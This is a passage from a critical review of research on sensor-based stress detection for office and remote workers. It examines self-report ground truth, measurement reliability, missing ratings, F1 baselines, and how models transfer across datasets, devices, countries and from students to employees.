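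### Chores, care and noise during working hours

A computer log does not record much of what happens in a home. *Stressors and Destressors in Working From Home Based on Context and Physiology* (Tump, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of the insurance company Cigna in the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong in 2021, during the pandemic. Of 202 participants, 198 completed the study. They wore a Garmin watch for a week and answered five short questionnaires a day, rating their stress from 0 to 100. A quarter of them had children under ten in the house during the workday.

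The researchers analysed three-hour blocks from working hours at home. They left out office days because there were too few to use. People reported more noise and more distraction by others and by daily life in the stressful blocks. In the calmer ones, they had more often taken a break, gone outside, exercised or talked to someone outside work.

The watch data showed the opposite of the laboratory pattern. Employees took at least a third fewer steps in the three-hour blocks when they felt stressed, and their heart rate varied less. Their average heart rate did not differ meaningfully, at 78.4 bpm in stressed blocks and 78.8 bpm in calmer ones. A model that had learned from treadmill sessions to treat exertion as stress would tend to label the calmer blocks as stressed and the stressed blocks as calm.

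Household work makes movement data harder to interpret. Vacuuming during a lunch break might be a welcome pause for one person and an added burden for another. Stress during working hours may also have causes outside work. If a child is ill in the next room, the employee may truthfully report high stress and the model may detect it, but an employer would be wrong to read the result as a sign of excessive workload.

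Tump and colleagues then compared two models. One used questionnaire answers and had an average F1 of 0.51, while the other used measures that sensors could potentially collect and had an F1 of 0.47. Random guessing scored 0.33. The researchers take the small gap between the two models as a sign that sensing could one day replace questionnaires.

That reading is too hopeful. Only four of the nine inputs to the "sensing" model came from the watch. Three were participants' own ratings of fresh air, sunlight and noise, and two were answers to the initial questionnaire about past burnout and family life getting in the way of work. When the researchers put all the significant predictors into one regression, none of the watch measures remained significant.

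The choice of baseline also makes both models look better than they are. Random guesses in the same proportions as the real answers have an F1 equal to the share of stressed cases, so about 33% of the blocks must have been stressed. Always answering "stressed" would then have a precision of 33%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.50, which is higher than the sensing model's F1 and practically equal to the questionnaire model's. The models may still distinguish stressed from calm blocks to some degree, but these F1 scores can't show that.

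The choice of labels also made prediction easier than it would be in real life. The app's slider started at 50, and many people seem to have left it there, so the researchers discarded every answer of exactly 50. This was a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it will also have removed answers from some people who really were in the middle, and a product in daily use would have to make predictions for them too.

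### Home days and office days

Hybrid workers produce different data at home and in the office. *Understanding Everyday Communication Patterns, Stress, and Productivity in Hybrid Work* (Feng, Kommineni and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 16 university office staff who wore a small audio recorder for four months. They spent about 70% of their working time in the office. Four times each workday, they were asked by text message where they were working and how stressed they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

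To protect privacy, the device kept only acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness, from 20 seconds of every minute. A model then estimated which speech came from the wearer. On three public sets of recordings, its error rate ranged from 14% to 29%. The researchers could not check the model on their own participants' speech because they had not stored any audio.

People spoke about twice as much per hour in the office as at home, and more energetically, but their stress ratings did not differ significantly between the two places. A model trained on office data to associate talking with stress would therefore tend to wrongly rate home days as calmer.

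The link between talking and stress may depend on where people work. In the office, stress ratings were 7.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in speaking time over the two hours before a survey. At home, they were 3.1 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The pattern was reversed for how energetically people spoke, with stress ratings 9.2 points higher at home and a non-significant 4.6 points higher in the office.

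The evidence for a difference between locations is weak, although Feng and colleagues interpret these results as specific to each location. One significant result and one non-significant result can easily come from the same underlying effect. The estimates of 7.5 and 3.1 differ by 4.4 points, and the published *p*-values imply a standard error of about 4.5 for that difference, if the two estimates are independent. The evidence for a difference in energetic speech is no stronger. With 1,668 stress ratings from 16 people, and probably only about 500 of them from home, the study is too small to establish whether the effects differ by location.

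A personalised model for a hybrid worker has to learn what a normal day looks like both on site and at home. Participants wore the recorder on an average of 40 days in four months, so someone who works from home 30% of the time would supply only about 12 home days in that period. Collecting as many home days as the 15 working days that Morshed and colleagues used could therefore take months, and longer still if the employee does not wear the device on every home day.

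## Studies of self-report as the standard of truth

Most field studies of stress sensing score a model by how well it reproduces people's own stress ratings. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (Gao, Ananthan and colleagues, 2023) examined 49 papers on sensing mental states, 46 of which used self-reports as the correct answer, or "ground truth". A low score can therefore mean that the model failed, that the ratings were poor, or that the sensor and the rating measure different things.

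### Felt stress and bodily arousal

In *Semantic Gap in Predicting Mental Wellbeing through Passive Sensing*, Das Swain, Chen and colleagues (2022) used data from sensors and social media to predict how stressed people said they were and, separately, how long they spent in a state of high arousal, inferred from heart rate. Signals with social and language content were better at predicting self-reported stress, while behavioural signals were better at predicting arousal. The "semantic gap" is the mismatch between what people feel and what they say they feel.

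Sensor error could produce such a mismatch. Heart rate also rises with movement, so behavioural signals may predict "arousal" inferred from heart rate partly because both reflect physical activity. Gao and colleagues doubt that this kind of arousal is a reliable measure of mental wellbeing. Self-report has a similar problem, because a person's posts and questionnaire answers both depend on how willing they are to put distress into words.

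The other explanation is that felt stress and bodily arousal are different things. An employee who expects to lose their job may feel dreadful while their pulse is slow. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* (Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which suppressing the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating, during a stressful social task did not change participants' stress ratings. The feeling evidently doesn't depend on the bodily response, although the two may occur together in ordinary life.

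Vaessen and colleagues reviewed 36 studies that measured both self-reported stress and cardiovascular activity in daily life. Only 35% of the 135 analyses found a significant or marginally significant link in the expected direction. That is well above the roughly 5% expected by chance (taking "marginal" to mean *p* below 0.10), but it is poor support for substituting one measure for the other. The review covered blood pressure as well as heart rate, so noisy optical wristbands cannot fully explain the weak results. *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* cites a larger review of 104 studies, about half of which found that bodily responses rose with everyday stress.

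A better sensor would help only with the first problem. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) notes that acute stress has no agreed ground truth. It therefore tests its model against both the Trier test, which is done in a laboratory, and perceived stress in daily life. Adding heart signals made the model slightly better at finding stressful moments in daily life but slightly worse at recognising unstressed ones.

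Gao and colleagues suggest supplementing self-reports with software that recognises emotions from faces, speech or text. But this would mean judging one model by another. They also cite a study of information workers in which such software disagreed with the workers' own reports. If an employer wants to know how staff feel, a calm pulse or a neutral face does not prove that a worker's report of stress is wrong.

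### Weaknesses of the ratings

Many ratings come from a single question. Of the 13 measures of perceived stress that Vaessen and colleagues list, 12 have only one item. The wording varies and includes "stressed", "nervous", "tense or restless" and "overwhelmed". Two of the measures allow only yes or no answers. In eight of the papers that Gao and colleagues examined, the researchers wrote their own questions and did not test whether they were reliable or valid. In another eight, the researchers adapted an established questionnaire without checking the effect of the changes.

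People also use scales differently. Some avoid the extremes, so one person's 3 may describe the same feeling as another's 5. A person's mood when answering can affect the rating too.

Memory adds error when people answer at the end of the day. *Towards Accurate Non-Intrusive Recollection of Stress Levels Using Mobile Sensing* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes low recall accuracy as a known problem and reports experiments with reminders of location, activity and background sound. In *An ecological momentary music intervention for the reduction of acute stress*, participants reported 65 stressful experiences during the day, but 12 of these did not appear in the bedtime reports. Some bedtime reports were missing, so forgetting may not explain all 12.

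When researchers split a scale into two classes, their choice of cut-off can change how difficult the task is. Suppose 100 ratings on a five-point scale consist of 30 ones, 25 twos, 25 threes, 15 fours and 5 fives.

| Ratings counted as "stressed" | Share stressed | F1 of always answering "stressed" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 70% | 0.82 |
| 3 and above | 45% | 0.62 |
| 4 and above | 20% | 0.33 |

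One study that Sharma and colleagues reviewed merged the top three of five categories into "high stress". Any cut-off discards information. With a cut between 2 and 3, the score doesn't reflect whether a model can tell a 3 from a 5, but the model can be counted wrong when someone wavers between 2 and 3.

The rating and the sensor data may also cover different periods. Sharma and colleagues describe one study that paired one minute of sensor data with a label for 15 minutes, and another that paired two hours with a label for a whole day. Several studies used data from three days to estimate stress on the middle day, which a live system could not do because it would not yet have the next day's data. In *Using Smartphone Sensor Paradata and Personalized Machine Learning Models*, 158 employees answered questions in the morning, directly after work and in the evening. It is hard to tell from such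 ratings which part of the working day was stressful.

Das Swain and Lee narrowed this gap in a month-long study of professional call agents, who rated their stress for each call, but most jobs are harder to divide into separate episodes.

However, better timing may not be enough. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared students' stress ratings with smartwatch scores averaged over periods from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each rating. The link was very weak in all 15 combinations of length and placement.

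### Skipped prompts

*Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) reports that participants in EMA studies typically leave 10% to 30% of prompts unanswered. The share can be higher in long studies. Siepe and colleagues sent students four surveys a day for 85 days. Even after they excluded people with too little data from the stress analysis, which reduced the sample from 1,193 to 730, the typical participant had no stress rating for a third of the prompts. Only three of the papers Gao and colleagues examined reported a response rate.

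Many people invited to a study never join it. In the mouse-tracking study by Banholzer and colleagues, only about one in seven invited employees took part. If the busiest employees were the most likely to decline, even a perfect response rate among the volunteers would not make the sample representative.

Reiter and Schoedel used phone sensors to find out what people were doing when they ignored a prompt. They analysed 26,750 prompts sent to 592 people in Germany and could predict better than chance which ones would go unanswered. The best predictor was how often the person had responded before, followed by physical context, such as being at home or at work. The missing responses were therefore not random, but the study does not show that stress caused them.

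The music study was small but provides more direct evidence. At bedtime, participants described 14 stressful events that they had not reported during the day. They seem to have missed these reports mainly because they were short of time, such as when hurrying to an appointment, or could not use a phone, such as when driving, taking an exam or having an important conversation. A workplace stress detector would most need examples of such moments in its training data.

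Missing ratings compound the loss of sensor data. In the earlier example of a nurse's shift, 54 calm windows and 20 stressed ones remained after the sensor loss. If the nurse rates 80% of the calm windows and 50% of the stressed ones, about 43 calm and 10 stressed windows remain. The share of stressed windows falls to 19%, from 40% before any data were lost.

Researchers can partly correct for missing answers if the gaps depend on something they recorded, such as location. If people skip prompts because of the stress they would have reported, researchers can correct for the gaps only by making assumptions they cannot confirm from the data. Payment may raise the response rate, but Gao and colleagues cite a study in which a $250 incentive led to poor data, apparently because it attracted people mainly interested in the money.

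### Answers under observation

Repeated questions can change what they measure. *Restoration in Its Natural Context* warns that people may alter their behaviour or thoughts in response to prompts or visible sensors, and may become aware of inner states they had not noticed. An employee who has to rate their stress every hour might take more breaks, or dwell on a problem they would otherwise have ignored. A model trained during such a study may perform differently once the questions stop.

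Participants may also give answers they think the researchers want, or answers that make them look good. Employees have a further reason to misreport their stress if their employer may see the ratings. Someone who fears redundancy might report less stress than they feel, while someone who wants more staff on their team might report more. These errors run in opposite directions, so no single correction can remove both. A model trained on these ratings would learn to predict the stress that employees are willing to report to their employer.

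Georgia Tech's *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers’ Performance* studies information workers' views about such monitoring. It identifies social acceptability and selective sharing of the results as key to future use, but it does not measure whether anyone altered their answers. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning employees to share their ratings with independent researchers only or with their manager as well. A difference in average ratings between the groups would show the effect of the manager's access, but not any distortion common to both groups.

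### How unreliable measures limit a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences rather than random error. Random error adds to the spread of the ratings and the sensor readings but not to the variation they share, so it weakens the correlation between them. If *R* stands for reliability, then:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_{\text{rating}}\times R_{\text{sensor}}}$$

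Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the self-report rating has a reliability of 0.6, and the sensor measure has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.27, and the share of variation explained would drop from 25% to 7.5%. With these reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.55.

*Reported Affect Changes as a Function of Response Delay*, which pools nine EMA studies, gives reliabilities for three scales:

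| Scale | Differences between people | Changes within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (two questions) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Negative mood (five questions) | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Stress of the current activity (four questions) | 0.95 | 0.46 |

Differences between people are more reliable because random errors largely cancel out over many answers. But even with a reliability of 0.99, people may use the scale differently. Someone who always understates their stress by one point answers consistently, so averaging does not remove the error.

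Single questions are usually less reliable than scales. In *Moment-to-moment affective dynamics in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, a three-question scale of negative mood had a within-person reliability of 0.73 among healthy participants. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of one question from that of a scale with *k* equally good questions:

$$R_{\text{one}}=\frac{R}{k-(k-1)R}=\frac{0.73}{3-2\times0.73}\approx0.47$$

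This estimate may be too low for a direct question about stress, because the formula treats everything specific to one question as error.

Unreliable ratings can make a model look worse than it is, but they do not explain all the poor field results. The general model in the ETH Zurich field study had a rank correlation of 0.078 with employees' ratings. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.10 (0.078 ÷ √0.6). The correction is approximate for rank correlations and does not account for the effect of noisy ratings on training, so more reliable ratings might help somewhat more.

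Sensor error does not excuse a product's poor performance, because the employer has to use the same sensor. Unreliable self-ratings also cannot easily explain why a model works for some people and not for others. Morshed and colleagues' model for remote workers beat random guessing only on people whose data it had already seen. All the ratings came from the same study, so they must have contained something that a model could predict.

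The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When people answer questions about anxiety and stress in the same survey, a passing bad mood can push both answers up and inflate the correlation. The formula cannot correct for skipped prompts or for answers altered to please a manager, because neither is random error.

### Predicting who is stressed and predicting when

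A pooled correlation that comes from differences between people can even hide the opposite pattern within each of them. In this invented example, two workers each give three ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | First rating | Second rating | Third rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A's stress | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worker A's heart rate (bpm) | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Worker B's stress | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Worker B's heart rate (bpm) | 80 | 79 | 78 |

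Stress and heart rate have a correlation of 0.85 across all six pairs of values, but −1 within each worker. If a model learned from the pooled data that a faster heart rate means more stress, it would correctly rate B as more stressed than A, but it would get the direction of every change in either worker's stress wrong.

Siepe and colleagues split each stress rating into the student's average and the deviation from that average. When a student's stress rating was one standard deviation above their own average, the watch's stress score was only 0.026 standard deviations higher. The link between students' average ratings and their watch scores was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

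An occupational health service that wants to offer support to the most strained employees needs to know how people's usual stress levels differ. It could learn much of this from a short questionnaire. A model might also identify strained employees from their age or general tendency to anxiety, and so fail to detect when a change in workload affects them.

Software that suggests a break needs to detect changes within one person. That usually requires many ratings from each user, because people's bodies and habits react differently. *Measuring affective state* followed 16 PhD candidates for nine months with Oura rings and phone data to model each one individually. Of the 34 studies that Sharma and colleagues reviewed, 28 used one model for everybody and six personalised their models.

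Researchers can check whether a model tracks changes within each person or differences between people by correlating its predictions with the self-reported ratings separately for each person, then averaging the correlations. If the pooled correlation is high but this average is close to zero, the model mainly distinguishes one person from another and would be useless for timing a break.

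## Tests of models on new datasets, devices and populations

Training a model on one dataset and testing it, unchanged, on another comes closest to what happens when an employer buys a stress detector.

*Evaluating the Reproducibility of Physiological Stress Detection Models* (Mishra, Sen and colleagues, 2020) calls a model repeatable if it works on data that the same team collected later with the same procedure, and reproducible if it works in a study with a different procedure. The cStress model, trained on 21 university students in a laboratory, reached an F1 of 0.81 on held-out students. With 26 more students, the same sensors and the same tasks, the F1 was 0.90. After its developers adapted the model to daily life and compared it with the self-reports of 20 people, the F1 was 0.72.

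### Other laboratories and other devices

Mishra and colleagues combined four laboratory studies from 2017 to 2019, with 90 participants in all, including high-school students, university students and corporate employees. Two of the studies recorded heart activity with a chest strap and two with an optical wrist sensor. *Stressor Type Matters!* (Prajod, Mahesh and André, 2024) reports that models trained on one chest-strap study recognised mental arithmetic well in the other, but did 15% to 30% worse on the wrist data. Performance fell by 20% to 40% when the researchers also counted sudden noises and ice-cold water as stress, even within a single study.

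Mishra and colleagues also found that a threshold chosen in one study did not work in the others. Most models give each window a probability of stress and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose that in the first study stressed windows score about 0.7 and calm ones 0.3, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.5. In a second study, the scores might be 0.45 and 0.2. The model still ranks every stressed window above every calm one, which gives a perfect AUC, but it never raises an alert. An employer would need to know the alert rate on its own staff as well as the AUC, because AUC does not measure how often the model raises alerts.

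Varun Mishra and a different group of researchers later tested the 2020 models on new people and more devices. Amin and colleagues recorded 35 undergraduates with four devices at once: a Biopac laboratory system, a Polar chest strap, an Empatica E4 wristband and a Garmin running watch. The students rested for ten minutes, then did three four-minute tasks: counting backwards in sevens, listening to unexpected loud noises and holding their hands in ice water. The table gives the median AUC per student. "New" models were trained on data from the other students in the same experiment, and "2020" models came from the earlier studies.

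| Device and data | Rest or arithmetic, new | Rest or arithmetic, 2020 | Rest or any stressor, new | Rest or any stressor, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopac, heart | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Biopac, heart and skin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Polar, heart | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Garmin, heart | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Empatica, heart | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Empatica, heart and skin | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

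With heart data alone, the 2020 models did about as well as the new ones on most devices. This is good evidence that a heart-based model can work in a new laboratory and on a new watch, as long as the task stays the same. The 2020 models did worse with the other stressors, probably because heart data separate these from rest less well. The 2020 models were trained only on rest and arithmetic, but the new models were also trained on the noises and the ice water and hardly did better.

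Adding skin conductance from the wristband to the heart data improved the new model but made the old one worse at recognising arithmetic, lowering its AUC from 0.91 to 0.72. For at least a quarter of the students, its AUC was about 0.40 or lower, which is worse than guessing. The skin data in the earlier studies also came from Empatica wristbands, so a change of brand cannot explain the drop. The same model worked almost perfectly with the Biopac's electrodes, so a cleaner signal seems to have mattered more than a matching device.

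Heart data from the Biopac's ECG were much worse for recognising arithmetic than those from the Garmin watch. A watch is unlikely to follow the heart better than an ECG does, so a fault in how the software extracted the beats is a more plausible explanation.

The good transfer also depended on rescaling. People's resting heart rates differ, so Amin and colleagues converted heart data to z-scores, which are the number of standard deviations a reading lies above or below an average. For example, if a student spends half of a laboratory session resting at 70 beats per minute and half doing arithmetic at 85, the average is 77.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so the z-score is −1 at rest and +1 during arithmetic.

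A working day has a different mix of activities from a laboratory session. Suppose an employee spends 70% of the day at a desk with a heart rate of 75 beats per minute, 20% walking at 105 and 10% under stress at 85. The average is now 82 and the standard deviation about 12. Stress therefore has a z-score of only +0.25, while walking has a z-score of +1.9, so a model that had learned the laboratory pattern would flag walking as stress. Prajod and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each person's data using a few minutes of recordings known to be calm. To do the same, an employer would first need to find out when each employee was calm.

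### Does the kind of stress have to match?

Prajod and colleagues studied which differences between datasets most harm a model's performance on new data. They calculated 22 heart rate features for every minute of four public datasets, then trained three types of model on each dataset and tested them on others.

| Dataset | People used | Stressful condition | Calm condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 15 | Speech and arithmetic before a panel | Reading, funny clips |
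| ForDigitStress | 40 | Mock job interview by video | The last part of the session, after the interview |
| VerBIO | 45 | Public speaking | Relaxation |
| SWELL-KW | 22 | Office tasks with interruptions or a deadline | Office tasks without them |

Models transferred well among the first three datasets in the table, which involve social stress, but not between those and SWELL-KW, where the stress came from the work itself. Sensor brand and stress intensity made little difference. Prajod and colleagues therefore recommend matching the type of stressor when a heart-based model moves to a new setting.

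The advice is sensible, but the experiment cannot show that the type of stress was the cause. In all three social datasets, people talked during the stressful part and were mostly silent during the calm part, while in SWELL-KW they typed during both. A model that had learned the effect of talking on breathing and heartbeat would have succeeded and failed on the same datasets. SWELL-KW was also the only dataset with non-social stress, so anything else peculiar to it could be responsible, including that its participants reported little stress in any condition. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a dataset in which people face social pressure without speaking, or speak at length without pressure.

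The device results of Prajod and colleagues are compatible with those of Mishra and colleagues, who attributed their drop in performance to the sensors, although the two seem to conflict. Prajod and colleagues analysed ECG and optical recordings separately, so they compared brands within each method but did not test the switch from one method to the other. Henry, Lloyd and colleagues tested that switch in *On the robustness of machine learning models for stress and anxiety recognition* (2023), using WESAD and a dataset of people watching emotional videos. They found that models transferred consistently only if the training data were clean. With poor recordings, models could learn noise patterns that happened to accompany the emotion but did not recur elsewhere. WESAD's optical signal from the wrist was often poor, probably because the participants could move their arms.

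Models can perform worse on a new dataset even when it was recorded with the same device. Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026), in *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, used four public datasets recorded with the same wearable, including WESAD and VerBIO. Within a dataset, deep-learning models had F1 scores from 0.69 to 0.96, about the same as simpler models that used ready-made features. On the other datasets, the deep models' F1 fell by 21% on average, and the simpler models' F1 fell less. Deep models learn their own features from the raw signal, so they have more opportunity to learn patterns specific to one laboratory. Further training on part of the new data narrowed the gap, but this requires labels from the new users.

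Earlier attempts to transfer models between WESAD and SWELL-KW had also failed. Prajod and colleagues summarise two studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which models trained on either dataset did poorly on the other and pooling the two did not help. In another study from 2023, researchers trained a model on SWELL-KW and two other datasets and tested it on WESAD. The additional data raised accuracy slightly but lowered the F1 score.

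Training a model on a more varied group of people does not ensure that it works well on a new dataset. *Cross Dataset Analysis for Generalizability of HRV-Based Stress Detection Models* (2023) used recordings of 74 healthy people aged 19 to 79, chosen to represent the French population by age and sex. Models trained on these recordings had F1 scores 12% to 14% lower on a second dataset than models trained on that dataset. For the stressed class alone, the F1 score was below 0.5. The participants were far more varied than the usual group of students, but they all went through the same sequence of relaxation, stress and recovery.

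### From the laboratory to daily life

All of these tests moved models from one experiment to another. In *How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress in the Wild*, Can, Gokay and colleagues (2020) followed the same people out of the laboratory, which rules out differences between people as an explanation. Fourteen students aged 20 to 25 took a version of the Trier test in which they switched from Turkish to English halfway through the speech. They then wore the same Empatica wristband from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. for seven days and rated their feelings every three hours.

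The best model reached 94% accuracy in the laboratory. In daily life, models trained on daily-life data reached at most 71% in the main test, while those trained on the laboratory data and self-reports reached about 74%. Can and colleagues conclude that laboratory training improves detection in daily life because laboratory recordings and ratings are less noisy.

That conclusion depends on how many of the test sessions were stressful. The students were relaxed in 73% of the daily-life data, so a model that always predicted "relaxed" would be about 73% accurate unless the researchers balanced the test set. They say they balanced the data by discarding surplus relaxed sessions, but the published percentages suggest they did not do so for every test.

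Of the 30 accuracies for laboratory-trained models, 26 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 241. For example, 72.61% is 175 out of 241. For models trained on daily-life data that used heart data, the main results correspond to whole numbers out of 126. These totals would fit if the laboratory-trained models were tested on all 241 usable sessions and the daily-life models on a balanced set of 63 stressed and 63 relaxed sessions. In that case, 178 of the 241 sessions were relaxed.

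| Trained on | Best accuracy | Always "relaxed" |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data with self-reports | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Daily-life data | 71.4% | 50.0% |

If this reconstruction is right, the study's results point to the opposite of its conclusion, because the models trained on laboratory data did barely better than always giving the same answer, while those trained on daily-life data had learned something. It is uncertain how much they had learned, because the researchers shuffled all the students' sessions together before splitting them. The best model trained on daily-life data was right 68% of the time on a separate test set, which appears to contain only 25 sessions.

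### FEEL and the case for real-life training data

The largest set of transfer tests, *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), covers emotion in general. It brought together 19 public datasets with skin conductance and optical pulse recordings, and sorted most of them into laboratory experiments, semi-realistic tasks such as mock interviews and exercise, and real life. It reduced every dataset to two yes-or-no questions, whether arousal was high and whether valence was negative, and compared 16 types of model.

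Singh and colleagues report that models trained on real-life data transferred well to the laboratory, and that laboratory-trained models were less consistent. The best of several models trained on real-life data reached an F1 of 0.79 for valence. For arousal, the best F1 was 0.72 in both directions, so real-life training had no advantage there. The results give limited support to the idea that a model can learn something general from messy field data, which would be encouraging for workplace sensing.

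F1 scores also depend on class balance. The last column of the table shows the F1 a model would get by labelling every segment as negative, calculated from the number of negative segments in each group.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 for valence | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real life | Laboratory | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Real life | Semi-realistic | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Laboratory | Real life | 0.76 | 0.83 |
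| Laboratory | Semi-realistic | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Semi-realistic | Real life | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Semi-realistic | Laboratory | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Only two of the six results, including the 0.79, beat the constant answer. This comparison assumes that F1 refers to the negative class. If it is instead an average over both classes, the baselines are much lower and the models look better. The scores for single datasets support the assumption. In 11 of the 19 datasets, the best F1 for valence equals or falls just short of the score for always answering "negative". In the Dapper dataset, for example, 90% of the segments are negative, and the constant answer scores 0.95 while the best model scores 0.94. In a dataset of university classes, where only 28% are negative, the constant answer scores 0.43 and the best model 0.41.

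Some of the transfer between devices looks weaker for the same reason. Singh and colleagues highlight an F1 of 0.81 for models trained on laboratory devices and tested on custom-made wristbands. Dapper is the only dataset in the wristband group, so a model that always answered "negative" would have scored higher.

The class counts may contain errors. According to the dataset descriptions, recordings of hospital nurses and of people with alcohol use disorder contain mostly stress, but the published counts list most of their segments as positive. The labels also mean different things in different datasets. In WESAD, Singh and colleagues counted neutral magazine reading as negative. In another dataset, they labelled running and jumping as negative and arm-waving as positive. A model that transfers between such datasets may be detecting exertion.

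The models did worst when they were trained on some real-life datasets and tested on another, which is the test closest to an employer's situation. The best F1 was 0.42 for valence and 0.49 for arousal. The way scores were averaged may partly explain why real-life models worked on laboratory data but failed on other real-life data. Always answering "negative" scores about 0.49 if each of the four real-life datasets counts equally, but 0.83 if all segments are pooled, with Dapper supplying 70% of them. The datasets also covered very different groups, with 15 nurses on hospital shifts in one, 88 people going about their daily lives in another, 42 students and two lecturers in class in a third, and 11 people with alcohol use disorder in the fourth.

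Even good transfer in FEEL would not amount to stress detection, because the tests across datasets treated arousal and valence separately.

### Why so many participants are students

Universities run most of these studies, and students are nearby, often have free hours during the day and will take part for a small payment or course credit. In field studies, nearly all students carry a smartphone, and many live within reach of the same campus network. Researchers can also schedule a study around exams, when they can be fairly sure that some stress will occur.

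Study samples can be very narrow. In *Machine-learning detection of stress severity expressed on a continuous scale*, the 42 participants with usable data were all bachelor students, 88% of them in psychology and 95% born in the Netherlands. Even with such similar participants, most of the R-squared values that the study lists for combinations of video, voice, speech content and physiology are negative, which means the models did worse than guessing the average.

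Students' days also differ from those of most employees in ways that sensors record. These are examples of how a model trained on students could go wrong at work:

| What the sensor records | A student | An employee | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Exams fall in the same weeks for everyone | Each team has its own deadlines | The model expects stress at the end of term |
| Location | Library, lecture hall, halls of residence | One site, or home all day | Long hours in one building look like exam revision |
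| Phone use | Frequent, at almost any hour | The phone may stay in a locker | A shift without phone use looks like sleep or withdrawal |
| Sleep | Late and irregular | Fixed by shifts or by children | An early start looks like a disturbed night |
| Conversation | Mostly by choice | Often part of the job | A receptionist seems to have an active social life |

The shared timetable is a confound that a leave-one-subject-out test cannot expose, because a held-out classmate has the same exam weeks.

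Heart rate variability also tends to fall with age. Singh and colleagues trained models on people aged 18 to 25 and tested them on older participants, and vice versa. For valence, F1 was between 0.67 and 0.73, higher than within either age group, which again may reflect class balance more than predictive skill. For arousal, transfer was close to chance. The older group included everyone over 25, so 27-year-old doctoral students were grouped with 60-year-old managers.

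### Other students, other years and other countries

All these differences affect phone-based models at once. In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* (2022), Adler, Wang and colleagues combined data from two American studies. StudentLife followed 48 students from a programming class for ten weeks in 2013. CrossCheck followed 61 people with schizophrenia for a year, between 2015 and 2017. Both recorded movement, conversations, location, phone unlocking and sleep.

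The two datasets were difficult to align. Only the questions on stress, sleep and calmness were similar enough to compare, and the students had answered the calmness question too rarely for it to be useful. Every sensor feature except distance travelled also had a significantly different distribution in the two groups.

For each person, Adler and colleagues compared a model trained on other people from the same study with one trained on both studies. They repeated this with 432 combinations of settings and counted how often the model did significantly better than guessing the average rating in the training data.

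| Stress predicted for | Trained on the same study | Trained on both studies |
|---|---|---|
| People with schizophrenia | 28 of 432 | 86 of 432 |
| Students | 9 of 432 | 16 of 432 |

At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 of 432 tests would succeed by chance if the models had no skill. The combined data helped to predict stress in the patients, at least under some settings, but there was no sign that either the combined or the single-study data predicted it in the students. Only nine students had given enough stress ratings to be tested, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The lowest errors were similar with combined and single-study data, which suggests that pooling made a usable model easier to find but did not make the best one much better.

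Adler and colleagues' result supports adding varied data to the training set. It is not evidence that a model trained only on students would work on a different population, because they did not train a model on one group alone and test it on the other.

*GLOBEM Dataset* (2022), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, addresses the narrower question of whether a model trained on one year's students works on the next year's. The dataset contains phone and wearable data collected over four years from nearly 500 students at one American university. The researchers tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression, including some designed to generalise to new datasets, and concluded that none yet generalised adequately. Depression changes more slowly than stress, so the scores do not apply directly to stress detection. But these students shared a campus and much of the same equipment, and an employer's staff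 would differ far more from the training data. The four years also included the start of the pandemic, which changed movement and social contact so much that the results may overstate how much performance drops between ordinary years.

*Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2023) compared models within and across countries, using about 329,000 mood reports from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. The best models were trained on data from the person's own country, including some from that person. Models trained in other countries did worse, even when they included some of the person's own data. A multinational company that calibrated a system on its Danish staff could therefore expect it to do worse in Mexico, although office habits may vary less between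 countries than student life does.

### From students to employees

Very few studies have trained a model on students and tested it on employees. The most direct comparison is *Forecasting stress, mood, and health from daytime physiology in office workers and students*, by Umematsu, Sano and colleagues (2020). They used wristband data from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. to predict how 39 employees of a Japanese technology company and 201 college students in New England would feel the next morning, on scales from 0 to 100.

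With separate models for each group, the average error for stress was 13.5 points for the employees and 20.3 for the students. Some of this difference could come from how much each group's ratings vary, so it doesn't establish that office workers are easier to predict. If one group's ratings lie within 15 points of their average and the other's within 30, always guessing the average produces a much smaller error for the first group, even without wristband data.

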